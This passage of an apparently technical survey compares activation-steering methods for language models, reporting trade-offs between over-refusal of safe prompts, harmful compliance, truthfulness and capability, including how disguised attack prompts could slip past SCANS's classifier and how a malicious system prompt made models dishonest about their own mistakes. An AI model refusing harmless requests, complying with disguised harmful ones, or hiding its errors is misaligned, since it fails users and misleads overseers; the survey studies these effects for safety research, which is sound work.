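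Steering increased use of the contradicting passage by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy without a passage changed by −7 to +5 points, but accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell by 10 to 25 points in every model with every method. In Qwen2.5 7B, that accuracy dropped from 25% to between 1% and 8%. The vectors seem to have made the models rely more on any passage, whether or not it answered the question.

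Researchers also disagree about whether a model should follow a false passage. Gao and colleagues counted doing so as over-compliance in their experiments on H-Neurons, whereas Goyal and Daumé count it as success. Which view is right depends on whether the passage or the model's memory is the better source.

### Choosing a direction for each request

A fixed refusal vector steers the model the same way on every request. In *SCANS* (2025), Cao, Yang and Zhao instead choose a direction for each request, steering towards refusal if the request appears harmful and away from refusal if it appears harmless.

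To decide, SCANS appends a short agreeable opening to the request and records how the model's activations change between the end of the request and the end of the opening. It then compares this change with the average change for 64 known harmful requests:

score = average over layers of cos(change for this request, average change for harmful requests)

SCANS treats a request as harmless if its score is below a chosen threshold. The table shows results before and after steering. OKTest is a set of 300 safe questions that contain alarming words.

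| Model | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | Refusal of OKTest prompts | Refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 55.8% → 55.0% |

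On average, SCANS reduced refusal of safe XSTest prompts by 24.7 points and refusal of unsafe ones by 3.5. All four models still refused about 99% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but its directions came from other AdvBench requests, so XSTest is the harder test. The two smaller models also lost 3 to 7 points on MMLU.

The results depend heavily on the threshold, as these figures for Llama 2 7B on XSTest show.

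| Threshold | Refusal of safe prompts | Refusal of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 makes the model answer 60 more of the 250 safe prompts but refuse 12 fewer of the 200 unsafe ones. Raising it again to 0.80 makes the model answer only 14 more safe prompts and refuse 45 fewer unsafe ones. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 using these same test results, so the method may do slightly worse on new prompts.

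Classification errors can make the model behave worse than it would without steering, because SCANS steers towards both refusal and compliance. At a threshold of 0.60, the model refuses more safe prompts than it does unsteered, since SCANS steers it towards refusing the ones it misclassifies. Likewise, when SCANS misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, it steers the model towards complying, even if the unsteered model would have refused. Attack prompts that make harmful requests look harmless are an obvious way to cause this error, but the main safety tests of SCANS use plain requests.

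### Refusing with an alternative

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to make refusals more useful by steering the model to decline a harmful request and then explain the danger or suggest something safe. For example, a model asked to exploit a software vulnerability might instead give advice on reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

ALTSTEER combines two vectors. The refusal vector contrasts harmful requests that the model refuses with ones it answers. The alternative vector contrasts refusals that include an explanation and a suggestion with bare refusals of the same requests, and Kwon and colleagues remove its component along the refusal vector. The method steers only when the activations for a request point, on average, along the refusal vector. As the reply proceeds, the two strengths change:

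refusal strength = r × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = a × (1 + √(i/T))

r and a are the starting strengths, i is the number of tokens so far and T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. After 128 tokens, the refusal strength has halved and the alternative strength has grown by half. The reply should therefore open with a clear refusal and become more constructive as it goes on.

GPT-4o judged responses to 1,345 harmful requests from four benchmarks. Among responses that offer an alternative, "leakage" is the share that also contain harmful information. The final column is the share of all responses that offer a safe alternative.

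| Model | Steering | Offers an alternative | Leakage | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

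Llama 3.1 8B gave safe alternatives nearly three times as often with ALTSTEER. But the share of all responses that offered an alternative and also leaked harmful information rose from about 2% (24.5% × 8.6%) to 13% (74.6% × 18.0%). The refusal rate on each benchmark changed by no more than 1.2 points, because a response can decline a request and still leak useful details. The leakage figure excludes responses without an alternative, so it doesn't measure the change in total harmful compliance. Qwen2.5 7B already offered alternatives most of the time and gained nothing overall.

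The results depend somewhat on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ALTSTEER showed more leakage, and its rate of safe alternatives on Llama was 51.9%, still far above the next best steering method's 29.9%. A simpler approach, having the model rewrite its own bare refusals, matched or beat ALTSTEER at producing refusals with alternatives on all four benchmarks, but it needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request instead of one.

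ALTSTEER mostly changes what counts as helpful. It barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates on harmful requests and left its compliance with safe XSTest prompts at 93.6%. The improvement appears only when a refusal that offers a safe suggestion scores higher than one that doesn't. That scoring is reasonable for harmful requests, because some users may have a legitimate need that the suggestion meets.

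Offering alternatives instead of an answer is much less reasonable when the request is harmless. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process needs an answer, and the XSTest grading rules count a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. Steering towards alternatives also risks leaking harmful detail, because a more informative refusal has more room for it. In Llama, the refusal vector alone leaked the least but added no alternatives, while the alternative vector alone added many but leaked the most.

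## How is the trade-off drawn as a Pareto frontier?

One setting is often better on one measure and worse on another, as with ALTSTEER's two vectors. A Pareto frontier lets researchers compare such settings without first deciding how much each behaviour matters.

### Dominance

Suppose each operating point has a list of costs, such as the share of false answers and the attack success rate, where lower is better. (Subtracting a score from 100% turns a benefit into a cost.) Point A, with costs a_1 to a_m, dominates point B, with costs b_1 to b_m, if:

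a_k ≤ b_k for every measure k, and a_k < b_k for at least one

The Pareto frontier is the set of available points that no other available point dominates. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same definition for tuning machine learning models. They note that a real search only approximates the true frontier, because an untried setting might dominate those on the plot.

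For Llama 2 7B, the SCANS threshold of 0.70 dominates 0.65 because it reduced refusals of safe prompts without changing refusals of unsafe ones. Among the remaining thresholds, every reduction in refusals of safe prompts also reduces refusals of unsafe ones, so they all lie on the frontier.

### From a sweep to a plot

A fair frontier for a steering method takes five steps:

1. Split the prompts for each behaviour into three sets: one to build the vector, one to choose settings (validation data) and one for the final scores (test data).
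2. List the settings to try, including several strengths, several layers, and any other choices such as which attention heads or token positions to steer.
3. Run every setting on the same validation prompts and record every measure of interest.
4. Discard the settings that another setting dominates.
5. Run the remaining settings on the test prompts and plot their scores with confidence intervals, including any setting that now turns out to be dominated.

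*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) recommends ending the range of strengths where the model clearly degenerates, for example where its output hardly depends on the prompt. Within that range, it suggests choosing the strength that best expresses the target concept while keeping the loss of quality below a fixed limit.

Testing every setting on the same prompts makes comparisons more precise because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. If two settings give the same result on 480 of 500 prompts, the difference between their scores depends only on the other 20. To see how stable the frontier is, researchers can resample the prompts many times and count how often each setting stays on it.

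The separate test data matter because a setting may get the best validation score only by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that this risk is greatest when data are scarce.

### Truthfulness against harmful compliance

The worked example here is the truth vector that Mahmoud and colleagues built for Llama 3 8B. They trained it as a hallucination direction, so negative strengths steer towards truthfulness. The last column shows how many points attack success rises for each point of accuracy gained, compared with the previous setting on the frontier.

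| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | Price of each extra point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | – |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | Dominated by 0 |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 5.6 |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 2.0 |

Only −1 is off the frontier, since the unsteered model is both more accurate and less compliant with harmful requests. Moving from −2 to −3 adds 4.6 points of accuracy and 25.7 points of attack success, or 5.6 points of attack success per point of accuracy. This ratio is almost three times as high for the next step and low again for the last one.

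That pattern makes −4 a poor choice, although no single setting dominates it. If a developer used −5 for a random 47% of requests and −3 for the rest, average accuracy would be 23.0%, the same as at −4, but attack success would be about 50% instead of 68.7%. On a plot of safety (100% minus attack success) against accuracy, −4 lies about 18.5 points below the straight line joining −3 and −5. The mixture is useful mainly as a comparison, because in practice an attacker could repeat a request until the model happened to use −5.

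The best setting depends on how many points of attack success the developer would accept for one point of accuracy. Below 1.2, steering towards truthfulness isn't worthwhile. The best setting is −2 between 1.2 and 5.6, −3 between 5.6 and 7.9, and −5 above 7.9, so −4 is never the best choice.

The choice of safety benchmark changes which steering strengths lie on the frontier. On StrongREJECT, Mahmoud and colleagues measured attack success of 0.3% at strengths 1, 0 and −1, then 2.8% at −2, 40.9% at −3, 61.3% at −4 and 66.5% at −5. With these results, the unsteered model (strength 0) dominates strength 1 as well as −1. A mixture of −2 and −5 would also beat both −3 and −4.

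All these figures are point estimates without error bars, and some of the conclusions are fragile. Attack success at 0 and −1 differs by only two of about 500 AdvBench requests. Accuracy would differ by only five questions even if the test used 800 TruthfulQA questions, nearly the whole benchmark. The case against −4 is also uncertain. With 800 questions, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 1.5 points, and an accuracy that much higher would shrink the 18.5-point gap to less than 7. The jump in attack success from 2.2% to 27.9% and then 68.7% is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error is only about 2 points.

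### A theory of the best strength

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, set out to predict the shape of the trade-off mathematically. They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an ordinary question. The theory makes three assumptions:

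- At small strengths, the change in the last layer's activations is proportional to the strength.
- This change raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least some margin.
- On questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, the change is random with respect to the most likely answers, so it favours neither right nor wrong ones.

With s for strength and B for alignment without steering, the first two assumptions give a lower limit:

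Alignment ≥ tanh(ks + arctanh(B))

Here k is a constant that depends on the model and the margin. The tanh curve is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat near −1 and 1. Alignment therefore grows roughly linearly at first, unless it starts close to −1, where weak steering has little effect.

The third assumption leads to a loss of helpfulness that grows with the square of the strength. Suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers. Relative to the correct answer, steering raises the log-odds of one by x and lowers those of the other by x. Their combined weight was 2 before steering, and it is now:

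e^x + e^(−x) ≈ 2 + x²

The two shifts cancel except for the squared term. Because x is proportional to the strength, doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss.

If steering brings a benefit of a per unit of strength and a loss of b times the strength squared, then:

Net benefit = as − bs²

The slope of this curve is a − 2bs, so the best strength is s = a/(2b), where the slope is zero and the net benefit is a²/(4b). At twice that strength the net benefit is back to zero, and any higher strength is worse than no steering. With invented values of a = 4 and b = 0.5, the best strength is 4, the net benefit there is 8, and the net benefit returns to zero at a strength of 8.

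Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, using vectors for harmful and racist behaviour. Alignment followed the predicted S-shape. Performance on MMLU and a coding test peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, roughly as predicted. A strength of 2.5 changed the sign of the alignment score with only a moderate loss on MMLU. The constant k matched less well, because direct measurements of how far steering separated the two kinds of answer implied values of 0.1 to 0.4, but fitting the alignment curves required 0.5 to 3.

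The proofs also guarantee less than the formula for the best strength suggests. They set a lower bound on alignment and an upper bound on helpfulness, so helpfulness could fall faster than its bound. The claim that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached similar conclusions for difference-in-means vectors, using a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As steering strength increases, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. At small strengths, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, because training has already minimised that error and its slope is therefore zero at zero strength. At large strengths, the error levels off because the steering vector outweighs the prompt and the model makes the same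 predictions for every input. Experiments on 11 language models broadly supported these results.

The truth vector fits this theory only in part. From strength 0 to −5, accuracy rises by 11.7 points, an average of 2.3 per unit, although nearly all of the gain comes after −2. Attack success follows an S-shaped curve that is steep between −2 and −4, rather than a square law. Fitting b to the 1.4-point rise between 0 and −2 gives b = 0.35, which predicts a rise of about 9 points at −5, but the actual rise is 74 points. Fitting b to the result at −5 instead predicts a rise of 47 points at −4, where the actual figure is 68.

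This mismatch is consistent with the theory, because the square law applies only to abilities unrelated to the steered behaviour. If a truth vector overlaps with the refusal direction, its effects on refusal don't cancel. The log-odds of refusal then change in proportion to the steering strength, as in the earlier overlap calculation, and attack success follows an S-shaped curve.

The formula for the best strength is also of little use here, because the net benefit it predicts is too small for these tests to detect. Up to a strength of −2, accuracy rises by 0.6 points per unit, so a = 0.6. With b = 0.35 and equal weight on both measures, the best strength is about −0.9, and the predicted net benefit is a quarter of a point.

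### Measured losses of capability and coherence

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering damages reasoning and coherence. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written request, such as "be funny", into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 such requests while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o-mini rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

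| Model | Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
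| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

In the 8B model, combining a prompt with Auto Steer dominates Auto Steer alone, with better scores on all three measures. In the 70B model, Auto Steer produced the strongest behaviour and so stays on the frontier, but it lowered accuracy by 12 points. Prompting changed behaviour only slightly on average and did no measurable damage.

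The averages hide large differences between requests. With Auto Steer, the 8B model scored 60.8% when asked to be concise but only 24.7%, about chance, when asked to be educational. Part of this loss may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. They found that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text.

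Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tried to reduce the loss of coherence by steering fewer parts of the model. They suspected that steering the whole residual stream also amplifies unrelated information, so they looked for the attention heads where a trait first appears. For each head, they computed a difference-in-means vector from its output and scored the head by its dot product with the vector for the whole attention layer:

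Contribution of a head = (vector from the head) · (vector from the whole layer)

The researchers tested six traits, including humour, sycophancy and malice. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each had three heads, all in one layer, that scored highest for every trait. When the researchers turned off high-scoring heads in Qwen, the traits weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

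They then varied the steering strength at five places in the model and plotted a frontier of trait expression against coherence for each. GPT-4.1-mini scored both from 0 to 100. To compare the frontiers, they averaged the highest trait score at each level of coherence from 80 up. When adding humour to Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the residual stream after the attention heads and 17.8 for the residual stream after the feed-forward layer. The three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered adding and suppressing each trait in both models. Three of the four exceptions involved adding an undesirable trait to Llama. For hallucination, the three heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for the residual stream after attention.

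The evidence on MMLU conflicts. Sprejer and colleagues found large drops in scores, whereas Izawa and colleagues found that residual-stream steering changed scores by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made open-ended text incoherent. The written reasoning may explain some of the difference, since a model that becomes incoherent while reasoning is likely to reach the wrong answer. The steering methods and strengths also differed.

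Steering three heads may not work as well in larger models, because Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their frontiers also don't include refusal, so steering these heads could preserve coherence and still increase harmful compliance.

### How a frontier can mislead

A frontier can make an intervention look harmless if it omits the behaviour that the intervention damages. If Izawa and colleagues had plotted trait expression against MMLU, residual-stream steering would have seemed to do almost no harm. The figures for the truth vector don't include a measure of coherence. Some of the steered replies that Mahmoud and colleagues print begin with malformed words such as "I'm't", which suggests that the vector also damaged the text.

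Testing a method at one strength gives a point rather than a curve. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, which reduced accuracy, and they acknowledge that weaker steering might preserve more of it. Their results can't show whether a weaker setting would beat prompting. The default may also have a stronger effect on the 8B model than on the 70B model, which could explain why the smaller model lost more accuracy.

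Tuning on the test data makes a frontier look better than it is. Feurer and colleagues showed the problem by tuning a random forest, a standard classifier, to predict credit risk. They measured precision and recall, and scored each frontier by the area it dominates. Trying 500 settings instead of 200 increased this area on the validation data from 0.643 to 0.656. They then scored the chosen settings on test data, keeping only those that did not dominate any of the others, as a pessimistic estimate of what a user might get. This area fell from 0.606 to 0.572, because the longer search had found more settings that did well on the validation data by luck. Dropping the settings that did poorly on the test data would hide this, since a user choosing from the validation frontier can't know which ones they are. Yang and colleagues, whose SteerScope benchmark sweeps many steering strengths, acknowledge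 a similar risk in choosing one strength per method on the evaluation data.

Unequal search effort can change which method wins. Feurer and colleagues also tuned a linear classifier on the same task as the random forest. According to their figures, whichever classifier gets 200 tries beats the other with 50, even when the winner's pessimistic score is compared with the loser's optimistic one. A new steering method tuned over ten layers and ten strengths would have a similar advantage over a baseline with a single setting.

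Composite scores hide the trade-off that a frontier shows. For instance, multiplying truthfulness by informativeness can give the same score to a model that is usually truthful but often evasive and one that is usually informative but often wrong. The area score that Izawa and colleagues used also depends on the minimum coherence they chose. A hypothetical method might reach trait scores of 30, 60 and 80 at coherence levels of 95, 88 and 78. Averaged over coherence from 80 to 95, its score is 46. Lowering the minimum to 75 includes the third setting and raises the score to 52.5.

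Plotting only two measures can also remove good settings from the frontier. Suppose setting A gives 60% truthful answers and 5% harmful compliance, while setting B gives 58% and 6%. A dominates B on that plot, but if A refuses 20% of harmless requests and B refuses only 5%, many developers would prefer B. Four measures give six such plots, and a setting on the frontier for all four measures can still be dominated in every plot, because a different setting may dominate it in each one.

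The full frontier has the opposite weakness, because fewer settings dominate one another as the number of measures grows. Eventually nearly every setting is on the frontier, and it no longer narrows the choice. Developers can then set limits on some measures and optimise the rest. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend accepting a setting only if the data make it unlikely that its true error rate exceeds the limit. At strength −2, for example, Llama 3 8B complied with 2.2% of AdvBench requests. With about 500 requests, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 3.6%, so this setting would meet a limit of 5% but not one of 3%. A developer who tests many settings needs a stricter standard for each, because the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with every test.

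## Does steering only on selected inputs give a better trade-off?

A fixed steering vector acts on every input, even those that don't need it. A vector that helps a model refuse harmful requests also shifts its activations on exam questions and requests for recipes, and much of the performance lost in the trade-off comes from inputs like these. Conditional steering checks each input first and leaves most of them unsteered. It has usually given a better trade-off than fixed steering, but the improvement depends on how accurately the check identifies the inputs that need steering.

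### An on-off gate

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two vectors. The steering vector v changes the behaviour, and the condition vector c identifies the inputs that should trigger it. Setting up the method takes three steps:

1. Collect prompts that should trigger steering, such as harmful requests, and prompts that should not, such as ordinary instructions.
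2. Record the model's activations on both sets and extract a direction that distinguishes them. This is the condition vector.
3. Choose a threshold, θ, that separates the two sets as well as possible.

When a new prompt produces the activation h, the method compares it with the condition vector:

h' = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ

h' = h otherwise

In an invented example with two coordinates, c is (3, 4) and the threshold is 0.7. A plainly harmful request produces the activation (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.96 with c, so the gate turns on steering. A harmless request produces (4, −3), which has a cosine of zero, so the model answers as usual. A disguised harmful request produces (5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6, so the model is not steered. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would apply steering to the disguised request, but also to every harmless request whose cosine is above 0.5.

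SCANS and IDEEA also read the activations, but only to choose a steering direction, and they then steer every input. CAST doesn't steer inputs that fail to trigger its gate, so the original model handles them.

### How gate errors set the result

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of the idea on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list. The paper's autoencoder had 24,576 features and kept only the 32 strongest for each token.

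To find a feature for refusal, the researchers listed 52 features that were active while the model refused one harmful request. They amplified each in turn on 250 test prompts and chose the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most. Steering then "clamps" this feature, which means setting its value z to a constant, here 12:

x' = x + (12 − z)d

The vector d is the decoder's direction for the feature. On text where the feature is inactive, z is zero, so clamping always adds 12d.

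O'Brien and colleagues used a separate text classifier as the gate instead of a condition vector. The classifier is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the developers of the WildGuard benchmark fine-tuned to recognise unsafe prompts. The table compares no steering, constant steering and steering only on prompts classified as unsafe. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Measure | No steering | Constant | Conditional |
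|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts | 58.33% | 96.02% | 85.90% |
| Refusal of safe WildGuard prompts | 6.03% | 68.36% | 9.10% |
| Refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts | 90.50% | 94.00% | 94.50% |
| Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | 21.60% | 45.60% | 22.00% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 35.98% | 66.19% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (multiple choice) | 65.00% | 53.82% | 65.65% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 35.56% | 84.69% |

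Constant steering made the model refuse two thirds of the safe WildGuard prompts and nearly halved its MMLU score. The researchers found no refusals on the capability tests, so the lower score came from wrong answers, and on MMLU the model chose option C far too often. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could reduce performance even more, so the problem seems to come from this kind of steering in general rather than from steering refusal in particular.

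Conditional steering kept most of the added safety and avoided nearly all of the side effects. Weaker constant steering, with the feature clamped to 10, did not do as well. It refused 90.65% of the unsafe prompts but also 40.63% of the safe ones, and MMLU accuracy was 58.62%.

O'Brien and colleagues attribute the missing safety to unsafe prompts that the classifier judged safe. The table allows an estimate of how often this happened. If the gate fires on a share f of prompts, and its errors are independent of the effect of steering, then:

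Conditional rate = unsteered rate + f × (constant rate − unsteered rate)

For unsafe prompts, f is (85.90 − 58.33) / (96.02 − 58.33), or 73%. For safe prompts, it is (9.10 − 6.03) / (68.36 − 6.03), or 5%. These figures are calculated from the table and are not measured error rates.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong. The model would often refuse unsafe prompts that are obvious enough to trigger the gate anyway, so the prompts the gate misses may mostly be ones where steering matters. The refusal rate was 10.1 points lower with conditional steering than with constant steering. If steering would have changed the reply to every missed prompt, the gate would have missed only about 10% of unsafe prompts instead of 27%.

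By the same formula, a gate that caught another 1% of the unsafe prompts would raise refusal by about 0.4 points, while one that wrongly flagged another 1% of the safe prompts would raise over-refusal by about 0.6 points. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so even a low rate of false alarms could affect more people than missed harmful requests do.

It is also unclear how much the steering adds to the classifier. A simpler system would block every prompt that the classifier flags, without steering the model. Under the same assumption of independence, it would refuse about 89% of unsafe prompts and 11% of safe ones, almost the same as conditional steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use that differs more from blocking, which is to steer only when the classifier is uncertain about a prompt.

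The small changes in capability may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction rather than from gate errors. With the autoencoder inserted but no steering, the model scored 66.46% on MMLU, 66.25% on TruthfulQA and 85.67% on GSM8K, close to the conditional scores on all three. However, this explanation is uncertain because the researchers write that safe prompts bypass the autoencoder.

Another approach was to multiply the refusal feature's value instead of clamping it, so that steering would be strong only where the feature was already active. This is the same idea as neuron scaling, and it worked badly. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% without changing refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 raised refusals of safe prompts to 74% and cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. The feature is apparently slightly active on plenty of harmless text,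 and a large enough factor turns that weak activity into strong steering.

### Gated steering for refusal, hallucination and bias

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues tested a gate on more behaviours by running their five steering methods in three settings:

- The filtered setting is their usual one, which rejects any combination of layer and strength with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions.
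- The unfiltered setting drops this check and uses whichever combination steers the target behaviour best.
- The conditional setting also drops the check, but applies the steering only when a CAST gate fires.

Comparing the conditional setting with the unfiltered one isolates the effect of the gate. The filtered setting differs from the conditional one in both the gate and the filter.

Conditional steering gave the clearest improvement when the target was refusal. It was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its entanglement stayed near the level of filtered steering, which the researchers call a Pareto improvement. Because the steering suppressed refusal, the result shows that conditional steering is more precise but doesn't show that it makes a model safer.

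The conditional setting was usually the most effective of the three settings at reducing hallucination, and it only slightly increased entanglement. In Gemma 2 2B, one gated method reduced hallucination by 54.5% on questions whose source passages contradict themselves.

Conditional steering did worse for bias. Siu and colleagues say the gate fired too often because bias questions resemble the everyday instructions they used to calibrate it, which come from a dataset called Alpaca. The gates' F1 scores fit this explanation poorly. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a gate misses target prompts or fires on others. Across the 15 combinations of model and method, the median F1 was 0.96 for implicit bias, 0.90 for intrinsic hallucination and 0.83 for extrinsic hallucination. The gates for implicit bias thus scored higher than those for hallucination, where conditional steering worked, so a good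 score during calibration did not guarantee a good gate. The implicit bias gates may have learned to tell multiple-choice questions from everyday instructions, and then fired on the multiple-choice questions in unrelated tests.

Even with a gate, steering still affected some behaviours it wasn't meant to change. Steering Llama 3.1 8B against intrinsic hallucination made it more willing to help with harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgements. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering against bias sharply reduced accuracy on contradictory passages, and reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

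The entanglement measure also favours gated methods, because a method gets the best score, zero, if its gate never turns on steering for the non-target datasets. This benefits users with unrelated requests. But a score of zero doesn't rule out side effects on the prompts that do trigger steering, such as replies that contain fewer hallucinations but are also less informative.

### From a switch to a dial

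CAST applies the steering vector at full strength or not at all. AdaSteer (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead scales the strength to suit each input, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). It could therefore steer a doubtful prompt only mildly.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set the strength separately for every token at every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, works with any existing way of steering. At each layer, a small classifier reads the activation t of the current token and produces a gate value g between 0 and 1:

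g = sigmoid(w·t + b)

t' = (1 − g) × t + g × (steered t)

If the steering adds λv, this simplifies to t' = t + gλv, so the effective strength is gλ. With λ = 2, a token with a gate value of 0.9 receives a strength of 1.8, and one with a gate value of 0.05 receives 0.1. If an early layer has already moved a token away from the unwanted behaviour, the token's gate values in later layers are lower, so those layers steer it less.

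The researchers trained the gates on only 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences. Because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, they averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. To keep the classifiers from fitting noise in so few examples, they first reduced the activations to their five main axes of variation.

They then compared three steering methods with and without DSAS, at strengths from 0 to 10. The methods were contrastive activation addition (CAA), ITI and LinEAS, which trains the steering at all layers together. They measured toxicity in completions of prompts designed to provoke it, and utility by MMLU accuracy and by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. At any given level of toxicity, models steered with DSAS had higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity than models steered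 without it.

The table shows one point from each method's frontier, the lowest toxicity the method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

| Method | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
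| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS lowered toxicity by 1 to 6 points in all nine comparisons. CAST was less consistent, beating fixed CAA in both Qwen models but leaving toxicity in Gemma 2 2B at 14.1%, three times the level with fixed CAA. Gemma's MMLU accuracy and perplexity barely changed under CAST, as we would expect if the gate seldom fired. An on-off gate can therefore do worse than fixed steering when it misses too many of the inputs that need steering.

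Gating can protect unrelated text from the effects of steering without improving the text that is steered. In one demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from mentioning bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. Under fixed CAA, the story turned into a remark about computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, it remained a story about an old man and his children. But when the prompt was about bananas, the gated model wrote a garbled sentence about text files.

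DSAS depends on a linear classifier to distinguish unwanted activations from others. If the classifier can't, the gate values stay near 0.5, which is roughly fixed steering at half strength. The main experiments are good evidence that gating preserves capability, but they concern toxic language rather than refusal or truthfulness, so they don't show whether the steered models still refuse harmful requests.

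### Steering token by token in long replies

Steering has more chances to go wrong in a long reply because each altered token influences the ones that follow. Herbster and colleagues tested selective steering on long replies from larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used a malicious system prompt to instruct each model to be either dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive of a distressed user, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

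They compared three methods. All use a direction v of length one and an activation's position along it, ρ = h·v. Fixed steering moves every token by the same amount. The two selective methods act only on tokens whose position is below a boundary m, which a classifier learned from honest and dishonest replies (or compassionate and dismissive ones):

Target method: h' = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m

Mirror method: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m

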